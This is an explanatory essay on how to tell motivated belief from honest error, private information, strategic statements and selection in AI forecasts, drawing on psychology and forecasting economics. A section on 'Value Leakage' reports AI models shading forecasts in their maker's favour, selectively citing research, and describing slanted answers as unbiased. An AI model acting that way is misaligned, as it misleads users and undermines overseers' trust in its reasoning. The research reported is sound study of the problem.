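# Detecting motivated belief in AI forecasts

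## Forecasts, motives and the other ways a forecast can be skewed

AI forecasts are claims about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, by when, and with what effects. Investors and governments act on them. Company leaders, academics, campaigners and professional forecasters publish them, and many who do stand to gain or lose by the answer. A founder needs capital, for example, and a critic may have staked a reputation on earlier doubts. Psychologists have studied for decades how wishes affect beliefs, mostly under the name "motivated reasoning". Readers of AI forecasts have the practical problem of telling whether a forecast came from the evidence or from what its author would like to be true.

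In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and had founded the AI company xAI the year before, guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". No such system existed by the end of 2025. On 31 August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, compares the two forecasts in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) and argues that Musk's misses are always in the direction that raises his share price. Marcus offered both times to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply. Musk may believe the new date because the evidence supports it, or because an early date helps him finance his AI projects, or he may not quite believe it at all.

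### Probabilities, scores and evidence

A forecast is a claim about a future event that states or implies a date, a threshold and a probability. Musk's 2024 forecast had a clear date, but its threshold, "smarter than any one human", was loose, and its probability was only the word "probably".

Loosely defined thresholds matter more than they seem to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most valuable work, is just as loosely defined. OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome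 to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Anyone who had predicted AGI for 2026 without defining it could point to that announcement and call the forecast a success.

Once a forecast has a number, anyone can score it. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If a reader takes Musk's "probably" to mean 0.8, his score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, because the event did not happen. If it had happened, his score would have been (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question gets 0.25 each time, so Musk did a good deal worse on this one. If "probably" meant 0.6, his score falls to 0.36, which is one reason forecasters are comfortable with vague words.

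The Brier score also penalises exaggeration. A forecaster who privately believes 0.3 but publishes 0.8 can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.46. Publishing 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.21, the lowest possible given that belief. But chief executives are not paid according to their Brier scores, and investors can respond to the 0.8 long before the outcome is known.

One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since good forecasters sometimes give an 80% chance to something that doesn't happen. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can have a calibration record on the arrival of AGI, because it is a single event that had not happened when they wrote. They add that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry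 over to it.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio. For example, a test result might be three times as probable if human-level AI will arrive by 2030 as it is if it won't. Someone who started at 10% had odds of 1 to 9, which become 3 to 9, or 25%. Someone who started at 50% moves to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Both reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between them grew from 40 to 50 percentage points.

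### Kunda's account of motivated reasoning

The standard account of how wishes affect beliefs is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular answer, which she calls a directional goal. Either wish affects which memories, rules and arguments a person calls up. Someone who wants accuracy uses the ones that seem most appropriate, while someone with a directional goal uses the ones most likely to yield the desired conclusion. Money is only one source of directional goals, so people who own no shares can have them too. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, put most weight on identity, the sense of being a certain kind of person with certain views.

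In Kunda's account, people try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. They do not notice that their search was one-sided, so they keep what Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier researchers, calls an "illusion of objectivity". For example, a student who wants to succeed remembers past successes more readily than past failures, then judges their record to be good. In other experiments, people were more likely to apply a sound statistical rule, the law of large numbers, when it gave them the answer they preferred.

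Musk gave this sort of justification for his 2024 forecast. He argued that the amount of AI hardware coming online was growing about tenfold every nine months, if not faster, with many software breakthroughs on top. A neutral listener could accept that as a reason to expect rapid progress. The argument leaves out how much each tenfold increase improves AI's abilities, which the forecast date depends on, but an honest enthusiast could easily have made the same omission.

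Kunda's limit is probably weak in this field. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of some key inputs to AGI forecasts, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, span orders of magnitude. A forecaster who favours a particular decade can often find a respectable estimate that produces that forecast.

In the 1970s critics argued that people can reach an optimistic conclusion without being influenced by a wish for it to be true. People who expect to succeed may simply have succeeded before, and their prior beliefs would then explain the conclusion. Kunda's best reply comes from experiments in which people freely argue for a position they do not hold and afterwards move towards it. When experimenters gave the participants a tranquilliser, this shift disappeared, which is hard to explain by unmotivated inference alone. She was more cautious about biased memory search, and conceded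 that the case for it was "by no means ironclad". Hutmacher and colleagues, writing 35 years later, still list as an open question how a researcher can tell motivated reasoning from other processes that produce the same bias. The question is harder for a reader who has only one article and cannot run experiments.

### Five causes of a skewed forecast

Part of the confusion comes from the word "bias". Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, show that psychologists sometimes use it for partiality and sometimes for any systematic departure from a standard such as Bayes' rule. Forecasts can be biased in the second sense, leaning steadily in one direction, without any motive.

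The simplest cause of a skewed forecast is honest error. In the 1960s psychologists showed people coloured chips drawn from a bag and asked how sure they were about the bag's contents. People revised their beliefs in the right direction but less than Bayes' rule requires, even though they had no stake in the colour of the chips. A forecaster with the same habit would underreact to each new AI result and so repeatedly give dates that are too late. Sarma and colleagues describe an example of honest error from AI itself, a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

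Forecasts can also differ because people have different information or starting assumptions, as with the two people who ended at 25% and 75%. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. An engineer at an AI laboratory may forecast an earlier date solely because they have seen internal figures, unavailable to outsiders, on how much of the company's research AI already does. The same engineer has an incentive to play up AI's contribution, so both explanations could apply to the same forecast.

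Motivated belief is a sincere belief biased towards what its holder wants to be true. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, may have held such a belief. According to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an August 2026 interview, he said that after the release of GPT-4 in 2023 he had expected AI to upend the software industry quickly, and that he had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy. He still copied and pasted to deal with his email, although he had Codex, OpenAI's own agent. The mistaken belief suited OpenAI, but his wishes may not have caused it, since someone with no connection to the company could have made the same mistake. Sceptics can hold motivated beliefs too. A scholar who has argued for twenty years that a method cannot work has a strong motive to remember its failures.

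In a strategic statement, the forecaster makes a forecast they do not fully believe for its effect on listeners. For example, a founder might privately give a product even odds and tell investors it is nearly certain to succeed. Gloomy forecasts can be strategic too. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, charges that predictions of civilisational disaster bring AI companies press coverage and impress investors. That would be a reason to make such predictions, but showing that executives do not believe them takes further evidence. Some of their conduct fits the charge badly. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, reports that Altman put off selling shares to the public and gave safety work as the reason. A company may have other grounds for delay, but someone who talked up danger only to attract investors would probably want the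 listing.

The last cause is a selection effect, in which the forecasts that reach the reader are skewed by who enters a field, speaks up or gets quoted. If a hundred analysts' honest estimates average 2040 but reporters call only the ten with the earliest dates, the public might hear dates in the late 2020s, even though nobody lied or engaged in wishful thinking. Selection also happens before reporters get involved, because people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to found or join AI companies. Sarma and colleagues note that some laboratory leaders put AGI one to four years away, far earlier than the survey median of 2047. Motive and inside knowledge may explain some of that gap, but selection would produce some of it anyway.

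### Why the cause matters to a reader

Marcus remarks on the "absolute confidence and sincerity" of Musk's delivery, and suggests that Musk will keep making such predictions as long as they raise his share price. These are different explanations that call for different responses.

If Musk is saying what he does not believe, his stated reasons did not produce his date, and refuting them will not change it. A reader would do better to look at where he puts his own money, or at what he says when he has nothing to sell. If he has deceived himself, he believes his reasons, and the useful question is what he overlooked. Contrary evidence then has some chance of changing his mind, since Kunda found that people often accept an unwelcome conclusion when the arguments for it are strong. In experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their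 judgements reasoned more carefully, but telling them after they had seen the evidence had no effect. Demanding a justification once a forecast is in print may therefore come too late to improve it.

An honest optimist needs better data and perhaps a standing adjustment for past misses, not suspicion or confrontation. Honest forecasters sometimes correct themselves in public. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, which Sarma and colleagues consider a healthy sign. If the gap comes from private information, it makes sense to ask for the figures, and if it comes from selection, the remedy is to look for people who weren't quoted.

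A reader who mistakes a well-informed insider for a liar throws away the best evidence available, and one who mistakes a liar for an honest optimist will keep sending data to correct a belief the liar doesn't hold. Readers often can't tell from a single forecast whether its author is an informed insider, a liar or an honest optimist.

### A motivated forecast can be right

A forecaster's motive affects how much a forecast is worth as evidence, but not whether the event will happen, unless the forecaster can help bring it about. In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would probably bring "systems that can figure out novel insights". The prediction suited the head of a company that sells such systems, and it came true when AI systems found new results in mathematics during 2026. His position may have helped, since his company was building the models and, as Sarma and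 colleagues observe, optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and so may speed up what they predict. By September 2026 he was telling customers that Astra would be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", a remark quoted in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

Doubters with a stake in the outcome can also be right. Marcus has made a public career of questioning claims like Musk's and had good reason to want the 2024 forecast to fail, which it did.

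The likelihood ratio shows how much to discount a forecast from someone with a motive. Suppose a reader gives superhuman AI within two years a probability of 20%, and a chief executive then announces that it is coming. If he would make the announcement with probability 0.9 whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 20%. If he would make it with probability 0.9 if it was true and 0.6 if it was false, the ratio is 1.5, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1.5:4, and the reader should move up to about 27%. His self-interest doesn't justify dropping below 20% in either case, though readers who notice a motive are often tempted to do that.

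Dismissing a forecast because of the forecaster's motives is most dangerous when the forecast is a warning. X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, write that Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now support calls to slow AI down, perhaps for self-serving reasons, but that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic. A reader who is sure that the warning serves the three men's interests still has to estimate the danger from other evidence.

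## Why one forecast cannot show its own motive

Suppose two analysts, Anna and Ben, each publish a 60% chance that AI will do all of a software engineer's work by 2030. Anna has no stake in the answer. At the start of the year she put the odds at 0.5 (1 to 2, or 33%). She then read about a test result that she judged three times as likely if AI will reach that point by 2030 as if it won't, so she multiplied her odds by 3 to get 1.5, or 60%.

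Ben owns shares in an AI company and wants the event to happen. He started at odds of 0.25, or 20%, and the same test result should have tripled them to 0.75, or 43%. His wish doubled the odds again without his noticing, to 0.25 × 3 × 2 = 1.5, so he also publishes 60%.

Anna's and Ben's forecasts are observationally equivalent, meaning that different causes produced the same forecast. A reader sees only the 60%. Asking Ben how he got there may not help, because he doesn't know about the wishful factor of 2. He might wrongly recall starting at 33%, which was Anna's starting point, or he might say that the test result was six times as probable if the event is coming as if it isn't. Correct arithmetic gives 60% from either account.

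People who find something very likely because they want it to be true treat new information much as people with good earlier evidence do. An engineer who has watched AI systems improve for ten years will think a sceptical article weak, and so will an investor who can't bear to believe it. The engineer is reasoning properly, since a surprising claim deserves more suspicion from someone who has strong grounds to doubt it. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, trace this problem back at least to a 1993 article by Koehler, and list a 2019 article by Druckman and McGrath among the later discussions.

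Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, makes a similar point about beliefs observed at a single moment. Two people may disagree because they started from different beliefs, because they get their news from different places, or because one of them distorts what the news means. He writes the distortion as an extra term in Bayes' rule:

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × (appeal if true − appeal if false)

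φ measures how strongly the person's wishes affect their belief. When φ = 0, the last term disappears and only Bayes' rule remains. Ben's last term is log 2, which doubles his odds, because adding logarithms multiplies the odds. The published forecast gives the reader the left-hand side of the equation, but the right-hand side still has three unknowns.

Even an extreme forecast is not enough on its own to reveal a motive. If Ben had published 99%, a test result with a likelihood ratio of 3 would justify it only if he had already put the probability at 97%. A reader could reasonably doubt that anyone without a stake would start that high, but only by knowing what other people believe.

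Wishes also shift a forecast more when the evidence is vague. Andrew Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (2019) models a person who wants a conclusion to be both plausible and pleasant. If the evidence alone would give a bell curve of possible answers, the person's conclusion moves from the middle of the curve by the strength of the wish multiplied by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose a forecaster's evidence centres on 2035 and their wish for an earlier date has a strength of 0.1. With a standard deviation of two years, the variance is 4 and the wish brings the date forward by 0.4 years, or about five months. With a standard deviation of six years, the variance is 36 and the same wish brings the date forward by 3.6 years. A reader could hardly object to the larger shift, because many honest people with such uncertain evidence would name a date 3.6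 years from the middle.

### What a second piece of news can reveal

Anna's and Ben's forecasts may diverge when more news arrives. Suppose a heavily advertised AI programmer fails badly in its first year at several large firms, and everyone agrees that such a failure is half as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. Anna multiplies her odds of 1.5 by 0.5, gets 0.75, and drops to 43%. If Ben's wish affects how he weighs the new evidence as it did the old, doubling his odds, they become 1.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, and he stays at 60%.

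Good news would widen the gap. If a later result has a likelihood ratio of 2, it cancels out the bad news for Anna, who returns to 60%. Ben's odds rise to 1.5 × 2 × 2 = 6, or 86%, so he has gained 26 percentage points from the same two results.

The test depends on the words "everyone agrees". Ben could say that the failures came from clumsy management at the firms and show nothing about AI, so their likelihood ratio is 1. An honest person who thought so would also stay at 60%. Cultural Cognition's *Key Insight* points out that under Bayes' rule, people multiply their prior odds by the likelihood ratio, but the rule doesn't specify how to arrive at either number. Someone who gives evidence more weight because it fits what they already think can still multiply correctly.

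Little's model includes this kind of reasoning. A voter reads that a politician he likes has abused her office, and keeps his good opinion of her by concluding that the newspaper is biased. He may not have wanted to think badly of the newspaper, but his opinion of her now depends on it. Forecasters can do the same with a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, by deciding after a disappointing score that it was a poor test. Some benchmarks really are poor tests, so the complaint alone doesn't show a motive. Ben's refusal to change his forecast counts against him only if he and his readers agree on how strong the news is, preferably before anyone knows which view it will support.

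Ben could agree with Anna and still be influenced by a wish. The wish might have only raised his starting point from 25% to 50%. He would then read all later evidence just as Anna does and fall to 43% with her. *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (Little 2025) treats the problem formally. Little and Nunnari, who build on that article, call this kind of motivated reasoning nearly impossible to detect with any research design. They add that it does less harm in the long run, because people who read evidence the same way eventually converge wherever they started. For a forecast about the next three years, that convergence may come too late.

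### Messages that tell an honest person nothing

Experimenters can control things that a newspaper reader can't. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree that a test of motivated reasoning will succeed only if researchers vary the motive itself, and he argues that nobody had yet done so cleanly. Thaler instead left people's motives as they were and removed the information.

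He recruited Americans in June 2018 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 1,300 who finished, 987 passed his attention checks, and 897 of those preferred one political party to the other. He asked them questions with numerical answers, such as the murder rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. For each, they gave a guess they thought equally likely to be too high or too low.

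Each participant then received a message that the true answer was above or below their guess. The message came at random from either "True News", which always sent the correct message, or "Fake News", which always sent the wrong one. Participants rated the chance that their message came from True News. More accurate ratings improved their chances of a $10 bonus, under a squared-error rule like the Brier score.

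Participants who had called "above" and "below" equally likely had no reason to trust one message more than the other. Their guess fixed the likelihood ratio at 1, so nobody had to argue about the strength of the news. Thaler's design also rules out several explanations that don't involve motive, including the general underreaction to evidence found in experiments with coloured chips, because these would affect both messages equally.

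On the nine political topics, participants rated messages that suited their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. Ratings for messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, and strong partisans showed a larger gap than moderates. If the ratings lay evenly on either side of 50%, this gap would mean that a welcome message multiplied the odds by about 1.2 and an unwelcome one divided them by 1.2. That effect is much weaker than Ben's factor of 2, but someone who follows AI news every day has many chances to apply it. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

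Earlier experiments gave people partly informative news and tested whether they responded more to good news than to bad. Thaler counts three that found this and five that didn't, and attributes the mixed record to the large errors people make with such news even without a motive. His own result needed 7,902 ratings. If one Republican gives a message about rising crime a 60% chance of being true, that doesn't reveal their motives, because they might have given the opposite message 60% too.

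### Learning your side before or after the facts

Little and Nunnari wanted a test that worked with ordinary political information, which never comes with a known likelihood ratio. They relied on the order of the evidence not mattering when you multiply odds by likelihood ratios. Anna ends at 60% after hearing both the good news and the bad news, whichever comes first. But if learning which side you are on changes how you read everything afterwards, your final belief should depend on when you learn it.

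The researchers recruited 1,500 Democrats and Republicans for their first study and showed them six real ballot propositions that had supporters in both parties. One was Colorado's 2024 proposal to let voters rank candidates. Participants saw a reason for or against each proposition, and examples of politicians who backed or opposed it. The researchers chose at random whether the supporters came from the participant's own party, and whether the politicians or the reason appeared first.

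Several results looked like motivated reasoning. Backing from their own party's politicians raised participants' stated chance of voting for a proposition by about 12 percentage points, over twice the effect of seeing a favourable reason instead of an unfavourable one. People also rated reasons about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when those reasons fitted their existing view. But someone who sincerely trusts their party's judgement would behave the same way. Seeing the party backing first made no detectable difference to its effect. The estimated effect was about 0.8 points smaller, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 1 point. They acknowledge that the propositions were fairly neutral and that results might differ on more heated topics.

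The second study, also with 1,500 recruits, left out the parties. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write an argument for or against a proposition, with a bonus for persuasiveness. Some learned their side before reading four short pieces of information, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, participants arguing in favour were about 7 percentage points more likely to vote for the proposition than those arguing against. The gap was nearly 12 points among those who learned their side first.

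The 7-point gap has several possible explanations. Writing an argument may have persuaded its author, as happens to debaters, or participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Both would have affected the early group too, so the best evidence of motivated reading is the extra 4.7 points. Opinions began to shift towards the assigned side while people were still reading, and this shift accounted for about half of the extra gap. Little and Nunnari also expected people to remember convenient facts better, but found no clear evidence that they did.

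These results suggest that having to defend a position distorts judgement more than belonging to a side does. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. The same could be true of founders, campaigners and professional critics of AI, who argue their case for a living. However, the participants had only a small bonus at stake. The order test is of little use to readers, who rarely know whether a forecaster took a side before or after seeing the evidence.

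### Changing only the name of the company

No one can ask Musk the same question a thousand times and change his investments in between, but researchers can do something close to this with AI models. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the chance that "the AI bubble" would pop within five years. The user mentioned that they were thinking of investing in an AI company, and the researchers varied which of six companies it was. The company's name should not affect the chance of an industry-wide crash.

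A second question quoted a post by Gary Marcus arguing that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not the way to reach AGI. The researchers tagged one of the six companies at the end of the post and asked how likely any company was to reach AGI with such models by 2035. Each model answered each question 21,000 times. The answers covered three wordings and included versions that named no company.

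The table shows how many percentage points the average forecast moved when the message named the model's own maker instead of another company. A lower chance of a crash or a higher chance of AGI favours the maker.

| Model | Maker | Chance of an AI crash | Chance of AGI from language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | −6.5 | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | −3.2 | +2.8 |
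| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −2.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | about 0 | about 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | about 0 | about 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | +1.2 | −3.9 |

The Claude models favoured Anthropic on both questions, the GPT models showed no lean, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. On the crash question, a model might have thought the user was asking about the named company's prospects, which would be a fair reason to change the number. That reason doesn't apply to the AGI question, which asked about any company. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, partly because they developed most of their tests on Claude. A model without a lean may simply have no preference for its maker. A preference that researchers infer from a pattern of answers may not be a wish in Kunda's sense.

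The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers had another AI model classify the reasoning by what a reader would conclude from it. On the crash question, Opus 4.7 acknowledged in 3.2% of its reasoning that its link to Anthropic was skewing its answer, the highest rate for any model on either question. The GPT and Gemini models never did so, though the GPT models showed no lean in their forecasts. The Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest on the crash question without saying whether it had affected the number. When the researchers examined Opus 4.8's full reasoning instead of the usual summaries, 39.1% of it presented the forecast as unbiased. The models rarely mentioned the conflict on the AGI question.

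Reading one of these answers closely doesn't help much in detecting bias. Opus 4.8 told a user who was considering Anthropic that the chance of a crash was 45%. In its reasoning, it weighed high valuations against the possibility that the technology would justify them, reminded itself to be objective about its maker, and considered figures between 40% and 60%. When the user named another company, the typical answer was 50%. A sensible analyst could defend either figure, and Betley and colleagues say they cannot determine whether any single answer was biased.

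A single forecast is weak evidence of bias, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose unbiased answers average 50%, biased answers average 45%, and both have a standard deviation of 10 points. A single answer of 45% is then only 1.13 times as probable from a biased model as from an unbiased one. If 100 independent answers average 45%, that average is more than 250,000 times as probable from a biased model.

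The reasons a model gives can shift along with its conclusion. In another test, a user weighed a better-paid but duller job offer and asked for relevant research. Claude Fable 5 sometimes cited a study on how employees can make their own work more interesting. It did so in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The study exists and is relevant, so a user who saw only one answer would have had no reason to object.

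### Comparisons open to an outsider

In all three experiments, the motive showed up only when researchers compared answers that should have matched. Someone reading a chief executive's forecast can't set up such a comparison, but can compare the forecast with what happened, the executive's earlier forecasts, other people's forecasts, and what the executive does.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes is the most direct check for motivated belief. If someone's wishes bias their forecasts, their errors should tend to favor the outcome they want. Thaler found a version of this: participants trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News because their guesses were already wrong in the direction that suited them, and messages from Fake News pointed further that way. Habits that have nothing to do with motive can also produce one-sided errors, so those errors need to be compared with what the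 forecaster stood to gain. Many AI forecasts also won't have an outcome to check for years.

A forecaster's earlier forecasts can be useful sooner. They come from someone with the same training and temperament, so a reader can ask what changed in between. Staying at 60% after news he had agreed was bad may reveal Ben's motive. The comparison is harder to interpret when several things change together. An academic who joins an AI laboratory gains a financial interest and access to unpublished results in the same week, so either or both could explain why they bring their date forward by five years.

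A reader comparing a forecast with other people's wants forecasters with the same knowledge but different incentives. They are scarce because the people who know most about a company's models usually work there. Former employees know a good deal, but some own shares in the company and others left on bad terms.

A forecaster's conduct is most useful for detecting strategic statements. Little points to studies in which Democrats and Republicans disagreed less about political facts once researchers paid for correct answers, so some of the original disagreement may have been insincere. Bets, investments and career choices similarly give people something to lose if their AI forecasts are wrong. They are less useful for detecting motivated belief, because the person sincerely believes the forecast. Ben, for example, thinks the chance is 60% and would bet on it as readily as Anna would.

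## Working out what the forecaster stands to gain

The best time to work out what a forecaster stands to gain is before reading the forecast, because readers search for evidence one-sidedly too, and anyone who already dislikes a forecast can usually find a motive that would explain it.

The job needs one sheet of paper. At the top goes the event, such as "AI does all of a software engineer's work by 2030". Below it go the forecaster's interests, which mostly fall under seven heads:

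- Money: shares, salary, and fees for advice or speeches.
- Funding: the grants, donations or investment that keep the forecaster's organisation going.
- Status: a name for having seen it coming, or for not having been fooled.
- Recruitment: people who would join because they believe the forecast.
- Regulation: rules the forecaster hopes for or dreads.
- Past commitments: earlier forecasts, books and career choices that the event would vindicate or embarrass.
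- Fear, and its opposite, hope: what the event would do to the forecaster's own life.

Next to each interest, the reader writes which way it would push this forecast and how hard, from 0 to 3. "Earlier" and "later" describe the date, and "safer" and "more dangerous" describe the effects. Keeping these separate helps because one interest can push on both. The reader can also write "can't tell." To judge strength, the reader asks what would happen to the forecaster if they published the opposite forecast next month. A tenured professor might get some teasing from colleagues, which rates a 1, while a founder halfway through raising money might lose the investment, which rates a 3.

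Some of a forecaster's interests are not financial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he began as a biologist hoping to find treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family, and that he moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up that work. Someone with that history has a reason to want powerful AI soon, whether or not he owns shares in an AI company.

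### Rewards for standing out and for fitting in

Pay can distort a forecast even when the forecaster doesn't care whether the event happens. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled economists whose employers reward them partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity they get for being the one who got it right.

Suppose ten analysts agree on the probabilities for the year AI will first pass some test: 10% for 2028, 20% for 2029, 40% for 2030, 20% for 2031 and 10% for 2032. A newspaper will profile whoever names the right year, and will draw lots if several people do. Nine analysts name 2030. If the tenth also names 2030, her chance of the profile is 0.4 × 1/10, or 4%. If she names 2028, which she thinks is a quarter as likely, she has no rivals and her chance is 10%. Naming 2029 would give her a 20% chance.

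The other nine can do the same calculation, so they spread out until one analyst names 2028, two name 2029, four name 2030, two name 2031 and one names 2032. Everyone then has a 10% chance, and anyone who switched would do worse. For example, the analyst who named 2028 would drop to 0.4 × 1/5, or 8%, by moving to 2030. Laster and colleagues prove that, in general, when only publicity counts, the number of people making each forecast is proportional to its probability. A newspaper reader would assume that the ten experts disagreed and that the analyst who named 2028 was an enthusiast.

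Penalizing error brings the forecasts back together if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the profile is worth $100,000 and each analyst also loses a fixed sum for every squared year of error. If the other nine forecast 2030, moving from 2030 to 2029 raises the tenth analyst's expected prize from $4,000 to $20,000 and her expected squared error by one. She will move if the penalty is $5,000 and stay if it is $20,000.

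Laster and colleagues compared the model with 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth from 1976 to 1995. Independent forecasters, who depend on publicity, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, while industrial companies, which mostly want forecasts for their own planning, differed by 0.37. However, the independents were not consistently higher or lower than the others, so the need for attention seems to have made their forecasts more extreme but not more optimistic.

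The model assumes that a forecaster has to be right occasionally. The paper also mentions a looser idea, the "Rolodex hypothesis", in which an extreme view is enough to attract attention, because journalists who want a pessimist call the person known for always being one. This idea fits long-range AI forecasts better than growth forecasts, because growth forecasts are tested against new figures every year, while a forecast for 2045 can bring its author twenty years of interviews before it can be checked.

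Concern for reputation can pull the other way. In Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, each forecaster combines an estimate that everyone shares with some private evidence:

honest forecast = w × private evidence + (1 − w) × shared estimate

The weight w is the precision of the private evidence divided by the combined precision of that evidence and the shared estimate. If an engineer's private evidence points to 2027, the shared estimate is 2035 and the two are equally precise, then w is 0.5 and her honest forecast is 2031.

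Her audience will later judge how good her private evidence was by comparing it with what happened. If people assume she is honest, they can infer from a forecast of 2031 that her evidence pointed to 2027. But she expects the event in 2031, so she would look better informed if they thought her evidence had pointed to that year. An honest person with that evidence would have said 2033, so she says 2033. In effect, she squares the weight she gives her private evidence, cutting it from 0.5 to 0.25. In a contest with many entrants and one prize, the weight rises to about 0.62 and she says 2030. The same engineer, with the same knowledge and no wish about the outcome, might publish 2030, 2031 or 2033 depending on how people reward her.

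Forecasters do not always gain by moving towards the shared estimate. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that once audiences expect forecasters to shade their numbers, forecasters stop shading and give vaguer forecasts instead. In the simplest case, they say only "high" or "low". Forecasters who already know they are good have a reason to exaggerate instead. If there is no shared estimate, neither reputation nor a contest distorts forecasts. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the reputation theory in a laboratory and found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.

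AI forecasters may feel pressure to conform even though they disagree about dates, because they don't all belong to one crowd. A start-up founder whose friends expect AGI in three years and a professor whose department expects it in thirty can each agree with their peers and still be decades apart. The pressure can be real, at least for young forecasters. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for bold forecasts, even when the forecasts were equally accurate.

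### Careers on Wall Street

Ottaviani and Sørensen deliberately leave out forecasters who profit when listeners act on their forecasts. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, later built a model that covers this profit motive along with reputation and contests. The profit motive is probably the most important of the three for AI, and the best field evidence on it comes from the stock market.

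Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, and the brokerage houses that employ them make money from selling shares in those companies. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 houses between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they looked instead at which analysts moved to more or less prestigious houses.

Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones about 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were mostly above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Accuracy mattered less when the analyst's own house had handled the sale of the company's shares, and during the boom of 1996 to 2000. Hong and Kubik think the houses valued optimistic analysts for helping to promote stocks.

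Promotion of this kind could create a selection effect even among honest analysts. Investors could create the same bias among AI founders by choosing which ones to back. The bias may be stronger among founders, because a stock analyst's forecasts can be checked every quarter, while a founder can raise several rounds of money before anyone can check a forecast about 2030.

### What AI forecasters have at stake

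The table shows the completed sheet of paper for seven common kinds of AI forecaster. The entries are typical directions, which may differ for an individual forecaster.

| Forecaster | Main interests and their push | Interests that push back |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | Investment, recruitment and sales: earlier, and safer | Rules that would burden rivals: more dangerous |
| Investors | Value of shares they own: earlier, with bigger markets | Bets against AI shares: later |
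| Consultancies | Fees for helping clients to adapt: earlier, with bigger effects | Clients who want reassurance: slower change |
| Newspapers | Readers' attention: whatever is most extreme | Journalists' fear for their own jobs: later |
| Academics | Grants for methods now in use: earlier | Long commitment to rival methods: later |
| Safety charities | Donations, recruits and influence: earlier, and more dangerous | Fear of the event itself: later, and safer |
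| Professional sceptics | Books, talks and a reputation for not being fooled: later, and less impressive | Looking foolish if AI plainly works: earlier |

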